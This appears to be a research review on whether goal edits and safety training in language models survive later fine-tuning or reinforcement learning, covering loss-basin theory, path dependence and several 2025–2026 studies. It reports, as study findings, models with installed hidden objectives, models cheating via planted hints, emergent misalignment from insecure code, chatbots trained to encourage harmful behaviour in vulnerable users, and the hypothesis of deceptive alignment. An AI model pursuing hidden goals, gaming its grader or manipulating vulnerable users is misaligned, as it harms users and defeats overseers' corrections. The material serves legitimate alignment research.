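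Preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, also failed. It cut the behaviour by about 1% on average in eight of the nine combinations and by 68% in the ninth. The loss depends only on how far the odds have moved since training began. Suppose the log-odds of the correct answer start at −40 and rise to −20. With the scale set to 0.5, a common choice, the loss is then about 0.00005, so training almost stops even though the model still practically never gives the correct answer.

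In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They describe supervised fine-tuning as often suppressing a behaviour only shallowly, so that it is easy to bring back, and GRPO as suppressing it more strongly. Some of their models followed planted hints in multiple-choice questions, much as in the other study. The others had been trained on insecure code and as a result gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. For example, one suggested expired medicines to a bored user.

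| | Hidden objectives | Planted hints | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of bad behaviour at the start | 98.5–100% | 70–72% | 29.5% |
| Data for supervised removal | the same questions, correctly answered | new questions with hints, correctly answered | general safety advice |
| Left after supervised fine-tuning | 5–38% | 5.9% (20B), 3.9% (4B) | 3.8% |
| Left after reinforcement learning alone | 2–100% | 6.6% (20B), 74.8% (4B) | 0.25% |

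The models' starting rates of misbehaviour explain much of the disagreement. If a model misbehaves 98.5% of the time on every prompt, all four samples will be bad in 94% of groups of four. At a 70% rate, this happens in only 24% of groups. The insecure-code models already behaved well most of the time, so reinforcement learning had plenty of good behaviour to strengthen. Another language model also scored their answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong, so two answers seldom earned exactly the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning had no examples aimed at the fault, because no particular cue triggered it.

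The initial rate of following hints does not fully explain the results. The 4-billion-weight model followed hints only 72% of the time, yet GRPO left the rate at 74.8% and cut accuracy on questions without hints from 46.8% to 25.1%. He et al. attribute this to a lack of variety among the samples, which is possible even at 72% because that average could include many questions on which the model always cheated. With one pass of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO, the final rate was 1.3%, though accuracy stayed low.

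A second difference is how strongly each method keeps the model near its starting point. The hidden-objectives group suggest that a penalty for moving away from it may have weakened their reinforcement learning. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues), an earlier version of the hint study, reports that the hint experiments had no such penalty.

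In the hidden-objectives results, the largest model already followed the grading code 91.5% of the time before anyone installed an objective in it. The later training was therefore opposing a habit the model already had, so the test on this model provides little evidence about edits.

### Which kind of removal lasts

The claim that supervised suppression is shallow rests on a different test, in which He and colleagues retrained the repaired models on the data that had caused the fault. After 18,000 examples of insecure code, the rate of harmful answers was 14.8% in the model repaired by supervised fine-tuning and 6.3% in the one repaired by GRPO. But the GRPO run had begun with a supervised stage, so the test compares supervised training alone with supervised training followed by GRPO. For the planted hints, the 20-billion-weight model was back at about 36% after 2,000 examples, whichever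 method had repaired it.

The hidden-objectives group instead followed the repair with ordinary training meant to improve ability. Their supervised repairs held, and the rate of the behaviour fell further, from 47% to 33% on new questions. The two studies therefore agree better than their summaries suggest, because supervised repairs survived unrelated training in one and weakened in the other under training that opposed the repair by deliberately re-teaching the behaviour.

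Ordinary supervised training sometimes reduced unwanted behaviour much more than reinforcement learning did. Preference optimisation had failed to remove the hidden objectives, but supervised training for ability cut them from 89% to 36%, while reinforcement learning for ability cut them only from 97.5% to 92.5%. The 4-billion-weight model still cheated 74.8% of the time after GRPO, but only 5.2% of the time after supervised training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

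He and colleagues propose a remedy for the shortage of useful samples. Their method, PEARL, records bad answers from the faulty model, cuts them off at random points and has the model continue from there, alongside its usual attempts from the beginning. Reinforcement learning then covers situations the model would not have reached by itself. On the planted hints, PEARL reduced the cheating rate to 2.0% in the 20-billion-weight model and 1.6% in the 4-billion-weight one, with no supervised stage beforehand. The fault could still be re-taught, though more slowly in the larger model.

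### Edits that reinforcement learning does not oppose

The same dependence on samples should make reinforcement learning disturb neutral edits less, and comparisons of forgetting mostly support this. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning when both performed similarly on the new task. They argue that many changes to a network would solve the new task, and that on-policy training tends to find one that changes the network's answers on that task as little as possible. Supervised training can end up with any change that reproduces the examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found, in a simplified model, that reinforcement learning forgot less when the network had several distinct ways of behaving, as language models probably do, but that supervised training could forget less when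 the network had only one.

In some cases, though, reinforcement learning weakens behaviour that it doesn't oppose. In the dispatcher experiments of Baines and colleagues, reinforcement learning without written reasoning removed most of the charter's advantage, although nothing in the data contradicted the charter. In the earlier version of the PEARL study, a model had learned both to follow hints and to write unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Supervised training against the hints left the rate of unsafe code at 86%. GRPO against the hints, after a short supervised stage, cut it to 41.5%, close to the original model's 45.5%, although the training did not involve code. When the training used LoRA, the rate stayed at 89.5%, so the effect may depend on how much of the network the training can alter.

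### Safety training as a buffer

Safety training is the most common example of an edit that a developer may want to survive reinforcement learning. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested whether it does. The researchers trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, to please simulated users, half of whom were easy to exploit. In the Therapy Talk setting, users discussed problems such as the temptation to drink, and the vulnerable ones gave better ratings to a chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's advice became for vulnerable users than for the rest.

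Larger models did less harm in Therapy Talk, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. To find out whether size was responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion weights that had never had safety training. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while the chat versions of the same size showed little or no harm. They conclude that safety training makes harmful answers so unlikely that the model rarely samples them, and reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that are sampled. The harmful answer here corresponds to the rewarded behaviour in the two-choice example.

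A chat model with 4 billion weights seemed to show the slow start in that example. The harm from its outputs did not rise for the first half of training, then rose sharply and passed that of two smaller models. The harm in 100 samples drawn from each model before training did not reliably predict the harm afterwards. This would be expected if the important probabilities were well below 1%. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, yet recovery in the example takes ten times as long from the second.

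In the other two settings, larger models did more harm. In Action Advice, users asked a general chatbot about risky things they had not yet tried, and in Political QA, users wanted their opinions confirmed. The correlations between harm and model size were 0.81 and 0.72, respectively. In one Action Advice exchange, a model told an aspiring fashion model who was thinking of smoking to stay thin that "you'd be a fool not to try".

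The researchers traced the reversal to the way the settings present vulnerable users. Therapy Talk gives the chatbot a therapist's role and explicitly describes a user as easily influenced. In Action Advice, the only sign of vulnerability is a message that seems to ask for approval, which larger models are better at noticing and responding to. When the researchers gave the Action Advice chatbot a therapist's role, the link between model size and harm disappeared. After they also described the users' vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style, the pattern came close to Therapy Talk's.

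The researchers compared models with and without safety training only in Therapy Talk, so this result does not establish that safety training makes things worse. They also used only GRPO, so their suggestion that supervised training would bypass the buffer is an inference, although the two-choice rates support it. The reward opposed safety training less than a reward for harm alone would have, because models could also please vulnerable users harmlessly by asking them questions.

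In all of these experiments, the old behaviour is rare only because training has made it unlikely. A network might also produce the rewarded behaviour in order to keep its goal.

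## Can an edit settle into a basin that training does not leave?

An edit that makes the old behaviour rare can last under reinforcement learning because the network gets too little experience of that behaviour to relearn it. Under both reinforcement learning and supervised training, an edit may also last because gradient descent is local and need not return the network to its earlier weights. The edit may have moved the network into another *basin*, a region of weight space from which noise-free training leads to a different minimum. If the network keeps the new goal at that minimum, further training will improve its score without undoing the edit.

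### Two valleys and a ridge

A loss with a single weight shows what it would take for an edit to settle into such a basin. Kim (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning*, models a learner with two stable states using the function (*w*² − 1)². The function is zero at *w* = −1 and *w* = 1, and the rise between them, which reaches 1 at *w* = 0, is the *barrier*. Suppose the network's old goal is at −1 and its new goal is at 1.

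An edit that changes *w* from −1 to −0.2 raises the loss from 0 to 0.92. The gradient is then about 0.77, so training lowers *w* back to −1. An edit that changes *w* to 0.2 raises the loss by the same amount, but the gradient is −0.77, so training raises *w* to 1. The rise in loss therefore doesn't show whether an edit will last. Training reverses an edit that raises the loss without crossing the barrier.

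The new minimum must also fit the later training data about as well as the old one. Suppose the later data favour the old goal and add 0.5*w* to the loss, so that the old goal's loss is lower by about 1.0. The barrier that keeps the network at the new goal shrinks from 1 to 0.55, while a network with the old goal would have to climb 1.55 to leave. If the added term is steeper than 1.54*w*, the new goal's basin disappears and training returns to the old goal from any starting point.

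Poor minima are also harder to find in networks with many weights, because the loss at a minimum must not fall in any direction. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review early work that compared networks to disordered magnets. It suggested that poor minima become exponentially rare as the number of weights grows, and that at most high-loss points where the gradient is zero, the loss still falls in some direction. They add that nobody has verified the assumptions behind the comparison for practical networks.

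### How long noise takes to cross a barrier

Even in a separate basin, an edit would not be completely safe. The noise from random batches can push the weights uphill, and a long enough run of unusual batches can carry them over the barrier. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, derived the average time this takes:

τ = (2π / |*H*ᵦ|) × exp[(2*B*Δ*L* / η) × (*s* / *H*ₐ + (1 − *s*) / |*H*ᵦ|)]

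Here *B* is the batch size, Δ*L* the height of the barrier and η the learning rate. *H*ₐ is the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape, and *H*ᵦ is the negative curvature at the top of the barrier. *s* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the path. τ is effective training time, so dividing it by η gives the number of steps. If both curvatures have size 1, *s* drops out and τ is 2π × exp(2*B*Δ*L*/η).

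| Batch size | Learning rate | Barrier | Curvatures | Average steps to escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 3.8 million |
| 32 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 1 | 4.55 billion |
| 64 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 2.3 billion |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 4 × 10³¹ |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 | 380,000 |

Halving the learning rate multiplies the number of steps needed to leave the basin by about 1,200, whereas it would only double the time an edit takes to decay inside a single basin. Leaving slows down so much more because the gradient pulls the weights back while the noise pushes them up, and with smaller steps the noise has to push in the same direction for longer. The basin's curvature matters as much as the barrier's height. Xie and colleagues found that the noise is strongest in steep directions, so training leaves a narrow valley far sooner than a wide one with the same barrier.

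Xie and colleagues tested the formula on a standard function with ten variables and on small networks, two layers deep and ten units wide, trained on four real data sets. They repeated each escape 100 times, and the escape rate depended on batch size, learning rate and curvature as predicted. The escapes took between 50 and 100,000 steps, so the larger numbers in the table lie far outside this range. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent with random batches, weak noise and a single escape path. If there are several paths, their rates add up, and a large network may have a great many.

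### Difference or ratio

Mori and colleagues reached a different formula by taking into account that the noise itself depends on the loss. For squared error, they showed that the strength of the noise is roughly proportional to the current loss, so a network that fits its data well receives little noise. Their escape rate is proportional to

(*L*ᵦ / *L*ₐ)^−(*B*/(η*H*ₐ) + 1 − *n*/2),

where *L*ₐ is the loss at the minimum, *L*ᵦ the loss at the top of the barrier and *n* the number of directions with substantial curvature. The ratio of the two losses matters, not their difference. At a loss of exactly zero there is no noise and the network never escapes.

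With a batch of 32, a learning rate of 0.001 and curvatures of 1, the exponent is about 32,000 unless *n* is very large. If the loss is 0.5 at the minimum and 0.0001 higher at the top of the barrier, the ratio is 1.0002. Raised to the power of 32,000, this is about 600, so escape takes 3.8 million steps, as in the first row of the table. If the loss at the minimum is 0.05 and the barrier is the same height, the ratio is 1.002 and escape takes more than 10³¹ steps. On this account, even a tiny barrier would hold a model that has been fine-tuned until it reproduces its examples almost perfectly. A model that trains on ordinary text would keep receiving noise, because the next word is often uncertain.

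The formula is a power law in the ratio of the losses, with the learning rate in the exponent, so it does not support Huang and Deng's summary of this result as a power-law dependence on the learning rate instead of an exponential one. Halving the learning rate to 0.0005 doubles the exponent to 64,000 and squares the factor of 600, as happens in the formula of Xie and colleagues. The two results differ on which barriers are hard to cross, but both imply that escape slows exponentially as the learning rate falls.

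The evidence for the ratio also comes from a very small network, with one hidden layer of ten units, which learned to tell odd digits from even ones. Mori and colleagues could not easily tell when the network crossed a barrier, so they measured how long the loss took to rise past a threshold. The results matched the formula with *n* set to 9. They chose that value to fit the results, although the measured curvatures suggested a similar value of about 10.

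Both formulas borrow from the physics of particles that heat shakes out of a hollow, and the analogy may not hold for real training. Some researchers believe that gradient noise sometimes produces very large jumps. If so, the time to escape depends mainly on a basin's width and hardly on its depth, according to Huang and Deng, who describe the question as unsettled. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tested six ordinary training settings and found that none behaved like a physical temperature. The steps in the table are best taken as a guide to which factors matter and roughly how much.

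### Whether large networks have separate basins

If the formulas are roughly right, ordinary training at a low learning rate would almost never cross a barrier of any size. It is harder to determine whether barriers exist between a network's old goal and its new one.

Researchers usually look for barriers by measuring the loss along the straight line between two trained networks' weights. If the loss stays about level, the networks are *linearly connected*. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning usually moves the weights so little that a model stays in the basin of the pretrained model it came from. Models that start from different random weights usually have a barrier between them. An edit made by a short training run can in principle cross a barrier in the loss used for later training, because the edit minimizes a different loss,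 but most goal edits probably do not move the weights far enough.

A barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't prove that they are in separate basins, since training can go round it. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) connected pairs of small language models, with about 30 million weights each, by a path with one bend. The barrier was about 0.05, compared with about 0.4 in earlier work that used a straight line. Both figures are upper limits, because a path with more bends might have a lower barrier. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight connections usually require two models to have shared the early part of their training, or the units of one to be reordered to match the other.

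In theory, an edit to some very large networks cannot get stuck behind a barrier at a worse minimum. Huang and Deng describe a proof that, in sufficiently large networks with a common type of unit, all the settings of the weights with a loss below any chosen level form one connected region. A path therefore leads from any point to the best solutions without the loss rising above its starting value. Huang and Deng conclude that the landscape is better described as a set of wide, connected valleys than as separate basins. However, the proof requires far more weights than are needed to fit the data, and a language model does not come close to fitting its pretraining text perfectly. For narrow networks, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* proves that the set of perfect solutions can split into separate pieces, and that different optimisers can end up in different ones.

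Training will not necessarily follow a level path, even where one exists. The path has no slope, and Xie and colleagues point out that it also has almost no noise, because noise is weak where the curvature is low. Two networks with different goals and the same loss could therefore sit in the same valley and stay apart for an entire run. The edit would survive because nothing pushes it back, as with a neutral edit, rather than because a barrier holds it.

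### Capability basins in language models

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, which reported a sudden collapse when researchers moved a language model's weights in random directions, also calls the region before the collapse a basin, but in a different sense. Its basins are plateaus in a model's benchmark score, while the loss itself varies smoothly across them.

The plateaus differ in width between skills and between models. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the safety plateau was as wide as the one for general ability, but the coding plateau was narrower. In an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, the safety plateau was much narrower than the one for general ability. The same amount of later training could therefore disturb a behaviour in one model and leave it intact in another.

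A wide plateau would protect a goal edit from random changes to the weights, but not from training that opposes it. The loss still has a slope inside the plateau, and examples that contradict the goal push the weights steadily in one direction. In the study, a very short move along the worst direction destroyed every ability tested. The plateau was wider along the direction of fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, but still narrower than along random directions. Ten training steps on harmful examples were enough to break Qwen's safety behaviour, while its mathematics and coding scores stayed the same.

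The study also proves a bound that holds for any later training. Suppose a model scores *p* on average when random noise of standard deviation σ is added to every weight. If training then moves the weights a total distance *d*, the average noisy score is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B's safety score, σ was 0.003 and *p* at least 0.9, so the guaranteed score falls to 50% at a distance of 0.0038. By comparison, the noise itself moves the model's 7 billion weights a total distance of about 250. One Adam step that changed every weight by 0.00001 would move them about 0.8, more than 200 times as far as 0.0038. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee that an edit survives even one ordinary training step.

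Wider plateaus helped in practice. When the researchers added random noise to a model's 127 million weights during pretraining, the plateaus grew and the model forgot less in later fine-tuning. They did not test whether the same holds for goals.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Two networks can solve the same task by relying on different features of the input, which is close to having different goals. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to recognise ten kinds of object in photographs. They added a small box to some training images, and its position revealed the object's class. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them, while networks trained without them relied on the object. The straight line between the weights of two such networks crossed a barrier of high loss, even after the researchers reordered the units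 of one to match the other, but a simple curve between them did not.

They then took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the networks mostly kept relying on the box when one was present. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 images without boxes, for networks whose original training data had boxes in 60% of the images. For the last column, the researchers replaced the picture but kept the box, and the score is the share of answers that followed the box.

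| Method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Picture replaced, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

Training on images without boxes neither rewards nor penalises following a box, so the habit survived, and the fine-tuned networks remained linearly connected to the originals, with no barrier between them. A barrier appeared when the researchers used a large learning rate, and those networks had stopped relying on the box. The same happened at small learning rates if every original training image had contained a correct box, apparently because such a network had learned nothing about the objects and had to learn them from scratch. In these experiments, barriers appeared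 where training had changed the network, rather than where the habit had persisted.

### Waiting for several parts at once

Even without a rise in the loss to block it, an old goal might also return slowly if it depended on several components that are useless separately. Dong studied how circuits of this kind form in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. Disabling one part of a circuit left a median of 17% of the ability, whereas 50% to 83% would have remained if each part had contributed separately. Restoring only some of the missing parts doesn't lower the loss, so the ability doesn't return until all of them happen to line up.

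According to Dong, the time training takes to rebuild a circuit grows exponentially with the number of missing parts. In tests of how circuits regenerate, each missing part multiplied that time by between 1.6 and 1.9. An edit that broke three parts of a circuit would then take about 2.6 to 3.5 times as long to undo as an edit that broke one. At least for circuits with few parts, this delays the reversal but does not prevent it. Dong studied abilities, such as continuing a repeated sequence, rather than goals. The physical version of the theory also rests on an assumption that nobody has proved for transformers.

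### The nearest cases to a trapped edit

Nobody appears to have shown that a barrier holds a goal edit in place. Showing this would require an edited network that kept its new goal under opposing training, had a gradient near zero, and faced a barrier on even the best curved path back.

The closest evidence of trapping comes from Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. They fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The copies differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the last layer. Some learned to use word order, while others mostly checked which words the questions shared. Networks with the same strategy were linearly connected, but there were barriers between those with different strategies.

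As training continued, networks well inside either group moved closer to its centre. The only networks that switched groups were some of the word-matching ones near the boundary. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the basins are distinct minima that can trap a training run. But they measured the barriers along straight lines, and random seeds, not deliberate edits, had determined which basin each network was in. Word matching also works on most ordinary pairs of questions, so the training data did little to oppose it.

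The connectivity-based fine-tuning in the table above is closer to a deliberate edit. Lubana and colleagues designed it to move a network until a barrier separates its new weights from its original ones, by adding a term to the loss that rewards high loss at points on the line between them. The resulting network ignored the box. It also classified images with a correct box less accurately than the other networks, so training on such images would probably oppose the edit. That training would directly test whether the barrier protects the edit, but they did not evaluate the network after further training.

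Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, searched for alternative minima in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on risky financial advice, which also makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They varied the learning rate in several ways, including sudden restarts and repeated cycles, hoping that some runs would reach a minimum that fitted the advice equally well without leading to those harmful answers. No run did so to any meaningful degree, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as the researchers tested more questions. They could not tell whether the runs had reached the same minimum or different ones that led to the same problem.

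In the dispatcher models of Baines and colleagues, a few contradicting examples were enough to override the charter motive, which is some evidence against strong barriers in large models. Any barrier around that motive was too low to matter at the learning rate they used.

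## Does the order of training favour earlier goals?

If what a network learns first shapes what it learns afterwards, an early goal might survive later training even without a barrier around it. Researchers call training *path-dependent* when the final network depends on the order of training as well as its content. If goals are path-dependent, later training might build on an early goal instead of removing it, even when that training would never have produced the goal by itself.

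### The argument that early goals last

This idea matters in the debate over *deceptive alignment*, the hypothetical case in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. In *Order Matters for Deceptive Alignment* (2023), David Wheaton argued that this is unlikely if the model understands what training rewards before it has any strong goal. Training can then direct the model towards a concept it already has, and a separate goal would bring no advantage. The order is dangerous if a model settles on some other goal, begins to care about the distant future and realises that it is in training, all before it understands what the training is for.

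In the discussion of the essay, one commenter doubted that a model that learned the right goal early would keep it. The commenter argued that once the model could plan far ahead, a great many long-term goals would lead it to score well in training, and slight pressures such as weight decay might move it to one of those. An agent too naive to game its training, the commenter added, is probably also too naive to protect its goal from change, and its goal may never give it a reason to learn how.

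Another commenter replied that the early goal would persist even if the agent did nothing to protect it. An agent that has learned to seek apples gets most of its rewards from finding them, so training strengthens the apple-seeking further. Other goals might score just as well, but the agent would seldom have the experiences that teach them. The commenter allowed an exception for an event that counts strongly against the goal, such as a bad apple that makes the agent very ill. Once the agent understood that it was in training, it could also reason about how to keep its goal.

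The apple argument depends on the agent producing its own training data, as it does in on-policy reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are the same whatever the model's goal is. The argument also assumes that pursuing the goal keeps earning reward, but when further training opposes an edited goal, pursuing that goal rarely earns reward. Finally, the argument favours whichever goal the agent has when training resumes, which after an edit is the new goal rather than the earlier one.

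### Two goals in turn

To test the effect of order, Brown and Young trained 96 maze agents for 3 million steps to reach one kind of object, then for 3 million more to reach another. Preferences from the first stage lasted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and had also learned to like crosses. The second-stage mazes contained no diamonds, so nothing in that training penalised the earlier preference.

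The earlier goal had an extra advantage when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The second stage of training had mostly strengthened the first agent's preference for red.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the target's features until their sum reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and every feature is equally easy to learn. This simplifies their fitted model, in which shapes count for more than colours and features also affect one another. Under these assumptions, training produces the following values.

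| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross | Worth of a red diamond | Worth of a red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |

In both two-stage cases, the agent ends up preferring the object it trained on first. When the second stage begins, the agent already values the new object at 0.5 because it is red, so it has less to learn about the object's shape. If the two goals share no features, all four features end at 0.5 and the order makes no difference. This matches the experiments, in which order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

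Across all the agents, the order of the training stages mattered much less than their content. Brown and Young fitted the full model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in view. Its predictions of the agents' choices had an average error of 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that left out the order of the stages, 0.204 for one that left out the first stage, and 0.368 for guessing. Each agent had only one training run, and all of them played the same kind of maze game.

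Brown and Young relate the weak second goal to two effects known from other work. Networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training, and a feature that already explains the rewards can keep the network from learning others. Both effects would make it harder to give a new goal to a network that has trained for a long time.

### Safety and helpfulness in both orders

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) ran a similar test on four chat language models, each with about 7 to 14 billion weights. The models acted as agents in 144 simulated tasks, such as freeing disk space or updating a patient's medication. Other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. At first the models tended to act as soon as they could. When a request to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug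 left out the new dose, one model guessed it. After safety training, the same model asked the user for the dose.

Plaut trained the models with preference optimisation, using pairs of attempts that differed in safety for one stage and pairs that differed in helpfulness for the other. Some copies went through only one stage, and others went through both, in either order. Plaut then calculated how much of the safety training persisted:

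persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

A value of 0 means helpfulness training fully reversed the safety training, and 1 means it had no effect on safety. For example, if the safety score were 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after safety and then helpfulness training, safety persistence would be 0.84. Helpfulness persistence is the same calculation with the roles swapped. The table gives results for two settings, one with a tighter limit than the other on how far each stage could move a model from its starting point.

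| Model | Safety, looser limit | Safety, tighter limit | Helpfulness, looser limit | Helpfulness, tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Phi 4 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 1.05 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The helpfulness result is evidence against path dependence, although the safety result looks like an example of it. If training a goal first protected it, helpfulness should also have lasted when it was trained first. Instead, models trained for helpfulness and then safety were about as helpful as models trained only for safety. Safety training had the larger effect in either order.

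The reason is unclear. The limit on movement can't explain the difference, because it applied equally to both stages. Plaut suggests that safety training may leave a model near a local optimum for helpfulness too, so that helpfulness training can't improve it much. Plaut also considers it possible, though unlikely, that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Before any of this training, the models scored 2.17 to 2.69 for helpfulness but only 1.39 to 1.74 for safety, so helpfulness training had less room to change them.

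The helpfulness training may also have done little to oppose safety. Among the attempts that Plaut used as training data, helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated, so the more helpful attempt in a pair was probably not much less safe on average. But by the same reasoning, safety training should have done little to oppose helpfulness, and helpfulness did not last through it.

### Counting and replay

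Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, calculated how long early training would last in a learner that simply kept count. Their learner can either finish a task or obey a rule that forbids finishing it. At first people reward it for obeying the rule. Later it trains in a "sandbox", an artificial setting that rewards only finishing the task. After *r* rewards for obeying and *t* for finishing, it breaks the rule with probability

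(1 + *t*) / (2 + *r* + *t*).

After 100 rewards for obeying, the probability of a violation is about 1%. It takes 100 sandbox rewards to raise it to 50%, and in general a disposition learned from *n* observations takes *n* contrary ones to reverse. The first violation comes much sooner. If somebody checks one decision per round, a violation is more likely than not within 12 rounds after 100 rewards for obeying, and within 37 rounds after 1,000.

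The formula, however, uses only the total number of rewards of each kind. If the learner receives 139 rewards for obeying and then 14 for finishing, it breaks the rule with probability 15/155, or about 10%. The probability is the same if the 14 rewards for finishing come first. So this learner is not path-dependent, and its early disposition lasts only because more rewards supported it.

Brennan and colleagues then trained small networks, with two layers of 32 units, on 144 situations of this kind. Some networks used *replay*, drawing their training batches from everything they had seen so far. The others trained only on the newest observation. The table shows how many sandbox observations per situation each learner saw before it broke the rule half the time.

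| Earlier observations per situation | Counting rule | Network with replay | Network without replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 139 | 139 | 129 | 1 |
| 1,389 | 1,392 | 1,197 | 1 |

Lowering the learning rate did not stop networks without replay from breaking the rule. At all four rates tested, the lowest a tenth of the highest, they broke it more than 99% of the time within five sandbox observations per situation. A network with replay still obeyed the rule 88% of the time after 21 observations per situation. Networks also responded to the sandbox more slowly when more of their history was replayed. One measure of this delay was 154 observations per situation with full replay, 135 with replay of the latest 20,000 observations, and 8 with replay of only the latest 2,000.

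The same thing happened when the sandbox came first. After 14 sandbox observations and 139 in which people rewarded obedience, the network with replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time, as the formula predicts. The network without replay broke it less than 10% of the time after about 30 observations in total, fewer than one for every four situations. Networks trained by reinforcement learning also kept their behaviour only with replay, although the one without it took about 10 sandbox observations per situation to switch completely.

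Replay works because batches drawn from the whole training history still contain many examples that reward obeying the rule, so the later training does not only oppose it. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned their shipping dispatchers without replaying any of the charter documents, and the dispatchers behaved much more like the networks without replay. Brennan and colleagues have proposed a similar experiment on a language model but have not run it.

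### The pull of pretraining

Pretraining is the earliest influence on a language model and by far the largest. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that aligned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when trained further. They call this tendency *elasticity*.

Ji and colleagues start their derivation from the link between prediction and compression. With the right coding scheme, a token that a model predicts with probability 1/4 can be stored in 2 bits, and one it predicts with probability 1/2 can be stored in 1 bit. A model with a lower loss can therefore compress its training data into a smaller file. They treat a trained model as a single compressor for three collections of text: a very large one from pretraining, a small one from alignment, and a still smaller one from later fine-tuning. In their analysis, the probability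 of any piece of text is the average of its frequencies in the three collections, weighted by the size of each collection.

As the data from further training grow, the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data less well. Ji and colleagues prove that compression worsens faster for the alignment data than for the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly the ratio of their sizes. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment used 10 million, the factor would be about 100,000. Roughly, this is because the same amount of new data is a much larger addition relative to a small collection than to a large one. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more under the same force.

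The proof assumes that the responses in each collection follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few common responses make up much of the total. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the main weakness of their theory. The derivation also ignores order, as the counting rule does, because it treats all the data as if the model had learned them together. In this theory, pretraining therefore has the stronger effect because it is large, not because it came first.

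Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or favourable film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. During the second stage, the models' scores fell quickly and then levelled off. Models trained on more of the safe or favourable examples started this stage with higher scores but ended with lower ones. The initial fall was steeper in larger models, across three sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in versions of a small model that had more pretraining.

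This result conflicts with the counting rule, under which more training in one direction takes longer to reverse. Ordinary gradient descent may explain part of it, because a thoroughly trained model gives the contrary examples a very low probability, so their loss is high and their gradients are large at first. That would explain why the score fell faster, but not why it ended lower. Ji and colleagues attribute the fall to the model returning to its pretraining behaviour. However, the later examples directly opposed the earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't show that unrelated fine-tuning would have the same effect.

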